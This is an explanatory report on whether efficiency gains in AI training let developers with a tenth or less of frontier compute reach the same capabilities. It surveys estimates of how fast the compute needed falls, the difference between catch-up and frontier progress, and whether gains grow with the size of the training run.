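# Whether efficiency gains in AI training reach developers without frontier-scale compute

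## What efficiency gains are and who lacks frontier compute

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. This computing power, or *compute*, is among the largest costs of building a model, and only a few companies can pay for the biggest training runs. But the compute needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling as researchers develop better algorithms, software and data. These improvements are called *efficiency gains*. If they mostly help the companies that already have the most compute, only a few companies will have advanced AI. More companies and countries will have a given capability, and more could misuse it, if the gains also let much smaller developers build comparable models.

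### Counting the compute in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers inside it, its *parameters*. Developers cut the training text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In a training run the model predicts the next token, over and over, and software adjusts the parameters after each batch so that later predictions come out slightly better. A single arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of the run. A short rule estimates that total:

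C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and about four more to work out the correction. *NITP* (2026), a paper on a new training objective, uses the same factor and traces it to Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them on any one token. For these, N should count only the active parameters, as in *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training.

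For example, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, so C = 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12), or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would make the result more than thirty times too high.

The rule covers *pre-training*, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text and picks up most of its general knowledge. *Post-training* then makes the model useful for tasks. DeepSeek first trained copies of the base model on good worked examples, one copy for each domain, such as mathematics or coding. It then trained these specialists with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Finally, DeepSeek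 trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. This is a form of *distillation*, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). C = 6ND fits reinforcement learning badly because the model has to write out long attempts before it can learn from them.

### Measuring a gain

The usual measure of an efficiency gain is the *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG), the factor by which a technique cuts the compute needed to match the older method's performance. Davidson and colleagues introduced it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) to measure improvements made after training. They look for a smaller model that uses the technique and outperforms a larger one that does not. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

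*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extends the definition to whole training methods. If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C), and f(C) is the CEG at that level of compute. The factor f depends on C because a technique might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2 in a small run and by 20 in a huge one, which would be a *scale-dependent gain*. A *scale-invariant gain* has about the same factor at every scale.

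*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains achieved since some reference date. If a developer with a budget of 10^24 FLOP adopts a technique with a CEG of 2, its effective compute becomes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and its model performs as well as one trained with twice the budget under the old method. Alternatively, the developer can use 5 × 10^23 FLOP to match the performance that the old method reached with 10^24 FLOP.

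DeepSeek's own models give a rough real-world example. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that this later model's base version is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. It has 16 billion active parameters when writing text (fewer when reading a prompt) and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a CEG of a little over 2 within one company and one year. The figure is rough because it relies on DeepSeek's own evaluations and the rule leaves out some parts of the newer design. The gain also can't be attributed to any one technique, because DeepSeek changed the architecture and also credits better training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, argues that data may account for most of what people call "algorithmic progress".

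### A fixed capability and a moving frontier

Whether a developer with little compute can eventually reach a *fixed capability* is often confused with whether that developer can keep up with the *frontier*. A fixed capability is a level of performance held constant while the cost of reaching it changes. The frontier is the highest capability that anyone has reached at a given date, and it rises over time.

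Pilz, Heim and Brown separate the two in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Their *access effect* is the fall in the investment needed for a given performance. Their *performance effect* is the rise in what a given investment buys. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, illustrate the first with an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. (Part of that drop came from cheaper hardware, which their measure includes and a CEG does not.)

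The same efficiency gain produces both effects. Say a leading developer trains with 10^26 FLOP and a smaller one with 10^25, and some capability needs 10^26 today. Once efficiency gains add up to a factor of ten, the smaller developer can reach that capability with the same 10^25 FLOP. By then the leader has 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, still ten times as much as the smaller developer.

As Heim and Pilz state, this result assumes that every developer gets the same efficiency improvements and that nobody's investment changes. The gap grows if leaders keep their best techniques secret or raise their spending faster than others. It shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement is worth little. A leader can also eliminate the cost of entry by releasing an *open-weight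 model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

The argument over DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek released in early 2025, shows how the confusion arises. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites an estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, against what it calls a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's earlier o1. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks. If the guess is right, that is good evidence about reaching a fixed capability with a tenth of the compute, but much weaker evidence about whether DeepSeek could have matched whatever OpenAI was training by then.

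### How large the compute gap is

A *compute-poor developer*, as the term is used here, has roughly a tenth or less of the compute of the leading developers. The leaders' own figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
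| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that other chips are converted to H100-equivalents by their peak speed, and that the count includes both rented and owned chips. The count covers everything a developer uses the chips for, including serving customers.

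The compute-poor threshold also rises quickly. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A developer with that many two years later would have had about 6% of OpenAI's compute and would count as compute-poor.

The best evidence for Chinese companies is financial. MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put annual spending on compute for research and development at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, against about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, which is roughly 35 and 23 times as much. The gap with Anthropic is smaller. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, puts Anthropic's R&D compute spending at $4.1 billion in 2025. That is about 22 times MiniMax's spending and 11 times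 Z.ai's when the two companies' part-year accounts for 2025 are scaled up to a full year.

Not every Chinese developer is that far behind, and estimates of the gap disagree. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the national advantage at about 9 to 1, but one leading American developer's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to 1. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, described a gap of ten to a hundred times, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. These figures cannot all describe the same pair of companies. On Parrack's figure, the best-supplied Chinese developers are not compute-poor by the tenfold standard, while MiniMax and Z.ai plainly are.

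Most developers of open-weight models are in the same group, largely because many of them are those Chinese companies. That could change if one large company started or stopped publishing its models' parameters. Meta, which is in the table above, has done both.

The gap is much larger for academics. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI training) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Industry made nearly 90% of that year's notable models. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) also surveyed academics and found that 70% had direct connections between their GPUs. Splitting a training run across chips is slow without these connections. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would not fit in the memory of four H100 GPUs. Even if it did, repeating its pre-training on them at 35% of peak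 speed would take more than 200 years.

A small firm can rent chips instead. At the prices and chip speeds Denain and Wu assume, the same run would cost between $12 million and $55 million at 16-bit precision. Some start-ups could raise that much, but it would pay only for one run that works the first time, with no experiments beforehand.

### Two views of who benefits

One argument that efficiency gains mainly serve the largest developers is that a tenfold gap stays tenfold if everyone gets the same gain. To catch up, a compute-poor developer needs gains that its richer rivals do not get, and Epoch AI doubts that there are enough of them. Testing whether an idea still works in a large run takes compute, and the developers with the most compute can also pay researchers the most. Some techniques save more in bigger runs. Large companies can also copy methods from small companies' papers, and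 a developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Distillation favours the follower, but Epoch guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. Epoch acknowledges that its evidence is limited.

The opposing case is that techniques are information, so they are hard to keep from competitors and cost less to copy than to discover. Denain and Wu estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest went to finding out what works, and a follower who learns the answer can skip many of the failures. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. Scarcity may even help, because a company short of chips has more reason to gamble on a technique that saves them.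 The leaders also sell access to their models, so anyone willing to pay, or to break the terms of service, can use the outputs as training data.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The first is mostly about the frontier, and the second is mostly about fixed capabilities. Both are consistent with a world in which the same few companies always lead and everyone else reaches the same capabilities later. Those later developers matter to anyone worried about a particular dangerous capability. The remaining dispute is over how much later they get there and whether some gains never reach them.

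For an efficiency gain to reach a developer without frontier-scale compute, someone first has to find the technique, which is a problem if only frontier-scale experiments can reveal it. The developer then has to learn the technique from a paper, a new employee or a leak, or reconstruct it. Distillation partly avoids the need to learn the technique, because a student model can pick up abilities from a teacher model's answers without the student's developer knowing how the teacher was made.

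The technique also has to work at the developer's own scale and on its own chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes *compute-dependent* advances, which give little benefit or even do harm in small runs and pay off only in larger ones. A developer limited to small runs could gain nothing from such a method, even with every detail available. Chips can also limit the gains, especially for Chinese companies, because US *export controls* restrict which AI chips and chip-making tools can be sold to China and some other countries. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a small example of a hardware limit. The model stores many of its parameters in a 4-bit number format, but existing chips multiply those numbers by 8-bit ones no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could do this a third more efficiently, but developers can't get that part of the saving until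 they have such chips.

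## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model once the compute needed to train such a model falls tenfold. That takes about two years if the requirement falls 3x a year, and under seven months if it falls 60x a year. Researchers have published both rates, which differ partly because they measure different things and partly because the data are poor.

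### The baseline of 3x a year

The usual starting point is the work of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, on three standard collections of text. To these results they fitted a *scaling law*, an equation that predicts loss from the size of the model and its training data:

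L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset get, and the other constants come from the fit. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. The equation represents progress as a yearly increase in the effective number of parameters and tokens. For data, D is replaced with D × exp(β'(Y − Y0)), where Y is the year of publication and Y0 a reference year. The rate β' is how much the loss falls per year with the same data, divided by how much it falls when the data grow. Because compute is 6ND, adding the rates for parameters and data gives the rate for compute.

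Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7x a year that is usually rounded to 3x. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the version published at a conference later that year, the interval had widened to between 2 and 22 months, or a gain of 1.5x to 64x a year. As a simpler check, they also tracked how the compute needed to match two particular older models fell over time. This gave halving times of about 12 and 17 months, or 2x and 1.7x a year.

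The fitted rate implies a total compute saving of about 22,000x from 2014 to 2023, but no pair of models in the data shows a saving of even 10,000x. The method can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. It also leaves out post-training, so its estimates don't cover reasoning models.

### When good algorithms and large runs go together

The equation also treats all developers as having the same algorithms in a given year, which is false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this biases the estimated rate of progress. Suppose the developers with the most data in a given year also have the best methods. Both lower their models' loss, but only the amount of data is on record, so the fit attributes the whole improvement to data and overstates how useful data is. Since the rate of progress is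 the yearly improvement divided by the usefulness of data, the estimated rate is too low. If the best methods are used in the smaller runs instead, the estimated rate is too high.

Developers with better algorithms could tend to use either larger or smaller datasets. A company that is good at handling huge datasets is probably good at algorithms too, but a company whose algorithms already put it ahead has less reason to pay for a bigger training run. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes, with true progress set at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% a year when better methods went with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with smaller ones (−0.5). The exact figures depend on an assumption about how much developers' methods differ.

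Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. Controlled experiments, which hold the algorithm fixed, give an exponent β of about 0.37, while the fit to historical models gives about 0.04. The estimate divides by β, so a value nine times too small would overstate the rate of progress ninefold. Taken at face value, this correction reduces 3x a year to about 1.13x and lengthens the two-year wait to nineteen years. Whitfill offers it only as a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

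A rate as low as 1.13x looks unlikely given the results of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss, on fixed data, as fast as possible. Entrants can't win by choosing a different amount of data, so this selection problem mostly goes away. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) estimates that the compute needed to train models of this kind fell by about 1.6x a year between 2019 and 2026 with the data held fixed, and by about 2.2x a year with better data and better use of it. But entrants tune their methods to the contest, some of their tricks probably won't work in larger models, and the 2.2x figure depends on anecdotal information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019.

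### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest recent estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the effects of post-training.

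*Catch-up progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached. *Frontier progress* is the efficiency gains that leading developers achieve on their newest and largest models. Researchers can measure catch-up progress fairly easily by finding the first model to reach some level of capability, then looking for later models that reached it with less compute. Measuring frontier progress requires a comparison with a training run that never happened, such as one of today's largest size using the methods of two years ago, so researchers usually have to train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

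Catch-up progress could well be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can borrow the leader's outputs and methods and know that the goal is achievable. So a catch-up rate of 60x a year would not mean that OpenAI's own methods improve that fast. But the catch-up rate is the relevant one for estimating when smaller developers can reach an existing capability.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten *benchmarks*, or standard tests. For each of a series of score levels (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher fitted a line through the models that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line is the yearly fall in compute at that level. The slopes vary widely, with 8.6x a year at a score of 20, 210x at 25, 17x at 30 and almost 30,000x at 45. The median across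 all levels is 16x. The figure of 60x is a weighted average, and Scher chose the weights by judgement, giving more to levels with more data.

No line has more than eight models on it, and the lines for scores of 30 and above cover less than nine months. Because the analysis always takes the model that used the least compute, underestimating a model's compute can create a false record, while overestimating it usually has no effect. A couple of wrong entries pushed the estimate in an early version of the analysis to about 200x a year. Release timing can also distort the slopes. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and it performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction in one month is equivalent to 5^12, or 244 million times, a year.

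Two models from the same company, Alibaba, give a more believable comparison. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training compute fell elevenfold, equivalent to about 46x a year.

### Objections to the 60x estimate

A commenter on the post suspected that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 were driving the result, since many people think their developers used a lot of compute to make up for weak algorithms. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The concern still partly holds, because catching up with a wasteful leader is easier than catching up with an efficient one, and many leading closed models lack good compute estimates. Scher agreed that OpenAI's o1 would probably have reached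 Grok 3's level first and with less compute, which would have made the trend line for that level less steep.

The commenter also argued that later models do better partly because developers tune them to the benchmarks and because test questions end up in training data. Scher accepted both as important limitations. The size of each effect is unknown. They matter more for estimating when a developer can match what the older model could do in practice than for estimating when a developer can match a published score.

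Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, caused more disagreement. They use more compute to run but can need less to train. For example, the newer of the two Qwen models wrote about 60 million tokens on the full set of tests, against 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimates that it cost about $38 to run, against $3.40. Scher first answered that reasoning is just another algorithmic advance, like earlier changes in model design. The post also argues that running costs are usually too small to matter for catastrophic risk, citing a study in which a model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The commenter agreed that such costs are small for most of what models do today, but thought they matter for the hardest work that people now pay models to do. Both can be right, because running costs add up for a company that uses the model all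 day but not for a criminal who needs one working attack.

Scher forecasts that the compute needed will fall 20x a year, which is lower than the headline estimate, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. To make this testable, Scher predicted that a year after the September 2025 release of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, some model would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The critical commenter predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a fall of about 13x, but expected the scores to exaggerate true progress. The two central forecasts differ by a factor of 1.6, despite the disagreement over method.

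### The present range of estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate closer to frontier progress. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural log of training compute. Among frontier models, the score attainable with a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

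Because k is inside an exponential, small differences in it change the estimated rate a great deal. The Llama 2 family gives k = 0.20 and a rate of 4x, while Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and a rate of 20x. When the same team instead tracked the model that used the least training compute at each capability level, as Scher did, they got a central estimate of 10x and a range from 2x to 400x.

Anson Ho, the first author of both this study and the 2024 one, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI in 2026. Across the pre-training estimates, the error bars run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Ho's best guess, counting all kinds of training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Two kinds of evidence support a rate of at least several-fold. First, quite different methods all give such a rate. Second, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on MMLU,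 a test of general knowledge, which suggests 2x to 5x a year. The evidence for post-training is thin because developers publish little about the compute it takes.

| Source | What it measures | Fall per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Small models, fixed data | 1.6x | not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
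| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models, distilled ones left out | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10x | 2x–50x |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | 2x–200x (forecast) |

Policy documents take different figures from this list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3x to 60x. It also points out that any legal threshold set in training compute must come down as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that the sources still disagreed by an order of magnitude.

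### What the measured rate contains

Smaller developers can copy some kinds of saving more easily than others, so it matters which kinds make up these rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) attempts a breakdown. Byrnes acknowledges never having trained a language model, and the numbers are rough guesses revised after criticism from people who know more.

The core learning algorithm accounts for surprisingly little of the efficiency gain in this breakdown. The two large changes were the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and data. Everything else in this category combined has improved efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes also thinks the techniques that let models handle long texts are very important, but has no figure for them.

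Developers put a lot of work into making their software run well on particular chips. This might save 20x compared with a careless first attempt, but it can't keep compounding, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. It lowers cost and training time without lowering FLOP, so it doesn't show up in measures of training compute. Byrnes gives a larger role to better data, including text that stronger models have written.

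Byrnes doesn't count changes such as reinforcement learning for reasoning as efficiency gains, because they let models do new things. A commenter objected that a small model with such training can match a much larger one without it, so the training does save compute. The commenter is right for a developer trying to reach a fixed capability, and the training fits the definition of a compute-equivalent gain.

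If the learning algorithm has improved by only 30% a year, something else must explain the 3x baseline. Byrnes's explanation is that the transformer and the 2022 correction save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, as the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest. The measured saving would then have kept rising as runs grew, even without new ideas.

Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, now matches it for $73, about 600x less. Byrnes tentatively splits this into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from better-tuned software and 8x from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP count, so on these guesses the compute needed fell 40x over seven years, or about 1.7x a year, while the price fell 2.5x a year. Part of the disagreement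 over "algorithmic progress" comes from people treating price and compute as the same thing.

### What the difference means in practice

The table shows how much compute a capability would need two years after a leading developer first reached it with 10^25 FLOP. The costs assume the same rental prices used to estimate DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training cost at $12 million to $55 million.

| Fall per year | Compute needed after two years | Cost of the final run | Time for a tenfold fall |
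| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3x | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.4–6.3 million | 25 months |
| 16x | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP | $50,000–220,000 | 10 months |
| 60x | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP | $3,400–16,000 | 7 months |

A start-up with investors could afford the run if the compute needed falls 3x a year, and a person with savings could afford it at 60x. The 60x estimate in the bottom row is the least certain, because it assumes that a rate measured largely over periods of less than a year continues for two years, for a total saving of 3,600x. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that their results are not compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10x, the run would need 10^23 FLOP after two years, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be a year behind.

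That last step assumes the smaller developer can do whatever the record-setting developer did. The estimates show only that some developer reached the capability with little compute. They normally count only the compute used to train the model itself, so if it was distilled from a larger model, they omit the larger model's compute, as Epoch AI notes. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, but developers often don't disclose how they trained a model. Scher deliberately includes them, arguing that later developers will usually have stronger models to learn from unless those models' owners cut off access.

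A model that takes little compute to train can also come from a developer that has a lot of it. Alibaba made both of the Qwen models in the comparison above, and OpenAI made GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b. Companies like these can use their own larger models to produce training data, so a developer with only enough compute for the final training run may not be able to reproduce their results.

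## Whether efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run

A single yearly rate, such as 3x, assumes that a new technique saves every developer the same share of its compute. If large training runs save a larger share, the rate overstates what small developers get. The most thorough case that this has happened is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. They trace most of the efficiency gained in pre-training up to 2023 to two changes that save more in bigger runs, and conclude that better algorithms have helped the developers with the most compute more than anyone else. (They have revised the paper since November 2025, and much of the commentary still quotes the first version's figures.)

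### Small experiments with old and new designs

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The largest saving, 1.87x, came from normalising (rescaling the numbers passing through the network) before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. AdamW, the usual *optimiser* (the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters), saved 1.67x over an older one. A better way of encoding each token's position saved 1.44x, and nothing else saved as much as 1.2x.

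The savings from individual parts don't multiply, either, so testing parts one by one exaggerates what they contribute together. When the researchers put four parts back to roughly their 2017 versions at the same time, the modern design was only 1.33x more efficient than this older one, compared with the 3.55x implied by the separate measurements. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T.

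The researchers then trained three families of models at different sizes to see whether the savings change with scale: modern transformers, 2017-style transformers, and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design for language before transformers. As compute increased, the two transformer families improved at nearly the same rate, so the changes made since 2017 appear to save about the same fraction of compute regardless of scale. The LSTMs improved more slowly. An LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29x as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4.

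### Why the saving grows

The growth follows from the shape of the loss curves. Subtract the loss that no amount of training removes, about 1.9 in these experiments, and the rest (ℓ) falls as a power of compute:

old method: ℓ = P × C^(−p)

new method: ℓ = Q × C^(−q)

Suppose the old method uses compute C and the new one reaches the same loss with a smaller amount, C′. Setting the two losses equal gives

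C′ = (Q/P)^(1/q) × C^(p/q)

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio C/C′:

f(C) = (P/Q)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If the exponents p and q are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain grows with compute. The fitted exponents are 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so the gain f grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. The gain grows faster relative to the transformer's compute, increasing by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in that compute.

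If two developers whose budgets differ by a factor of ten both switch from LSTMs to transformers, the larger one's saving factor is 2.4 times the smaller one's. The gap between them, measured in the LSTM compute needed to match their new models, therefore widens from 10x to 24x. The smaller developer still gains a great deal, since the 7.9x saving applies to a transformer run of around 10^15 FLOP, which a single H100 can finish in seconds.

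### The two changes that save more at scale

An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a memory of fixed size, which must hold any earlier information used later. A transformer's *attention* mechanism lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. (A transformer can also process the tokens of a training text in parallel, which saves time but not FLOP.) Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers cuts training FLOP by a factor of about 77 at the compute budgets typical of 2017.

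The other change corrected a rule that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020 for dividing a compute budget between parameters and training data. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4x as large on only 1.9x as much data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2x each. They trained a model called Chinchilla this way, and the new rule is named after it. Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because his team used small models and didn't count all of their parameters.

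At the scale of those early experiments, the mistake wasted almost no compute. Assuming the Chinchilla loss equation is correct, Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute saved by correcting the mistake. It gives practically no saving at 10^19 FLOP, 1.2x at 10^20, 3.4x at 10^22 and about 18x at 10^24. The correction therefore mattered much more for large developers than for small ones. How much large developers gained is uncertain, because nobody knows how many of them had followed the 2020 rule.

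To estimate the total gain, the researchers extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with transformers built by the 2020 rule saves 352x, and the Chinchilla correction saves another 3.7x. Everything else saves 2.6x, including a 2x figure for mixtures of experts taken from other studies. These savings multiply to about 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Chinchilla changes, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total. In a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total saving would be only about 20x. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a total gain of 22,000x, which is 6.5 times as large as the 3,360x. Better data and untested techniques could explain the difference.

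On this account, any yearly rate of progress depends on the method used as the reference. If developers stopped inventing and trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, on budgets that grew 4.1x a year as those of notable models have, its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year. But its gain over a *dense* transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token, would stay at 2x on the researchers' assumptions, so the rate of progress would be zero.

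### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight old-model GPUs. The LSTM runs ended at around 10^17 FLOP, so the 3,360x figure assumes their trend continues for another five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised the first version for "heroically extrapolating" about that far, and pointed out that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale.

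Small errors in the exponents change the total greatly over such a long extrapolation. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain falls to 485x or rises to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout that range, so this conclusion is more certain than the total.

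The LSTMs may also have been trained with worse settings than the transformers. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each family, but they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas the field had spent years finding good settings for transformers. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for SGD, the older optimiser in the small experiments. Researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse than Adam (AdamW's close relative) for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made it perform nearly as well.

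The study leaves out much of what developers have worked on since 2023. It does not cover post-training or any innovations after that year, and it includes no experiments on data. Its conclusion is about pre-training loss, and pre-training is only part of what makes a current model capable.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, argues for a similar pattern, mostly from published results. It classes the transformer, which saved 20x to 50x, and mixtures of experts, which saved 7x to 11x, as compute-dependent. Compute-independent techniques such as layer normalisation saved about 1.7x each. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), team member Josephson put the compute-dependent share of all historical gains at perhaps 99%.

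Sanderson and colleagues also ran experiments on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention, which they class as compute-dependent, had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.67x in the smaller model and 0.93x in the larger one. A gain below 1x means that the technique wasted compute. Sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens, went from 0.52x to 0.96x.

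These tests do not establish the distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent techniques, as a critic argued about an earlier version of the paper. That version tested only one compute-dependent technique, multi-query attention, which is meant to make a finished model cheaper to run, not to lower its training loss. The team did not test whether it reduced running costs, so the experiments confirmed only that a few compute-independent techniques work in small models. The critic added that transformers are a huge improvement even at very small scale, and the 7.9x gap at 10^15 FLOP supports this. The current version also tests sparse attention, but that technique is mainly useful for very long texts.

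The published numbers also have problems. In the larger model, both compute-dependent techniques ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the team's definition should mean a gain of at least 1x. Three compute-independent techniques had a combined gain of 3.5x in the smaller model but 1.8x in the larger one. If that drop is real, the gains from these techniques also depend on scale, and they are larger for small developers.

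The definition also combines two properties that don't always occur together. A technique may save more in larger runs and still be well worth using in small ones, as is true of the transformer.

### Developers that already use transformers

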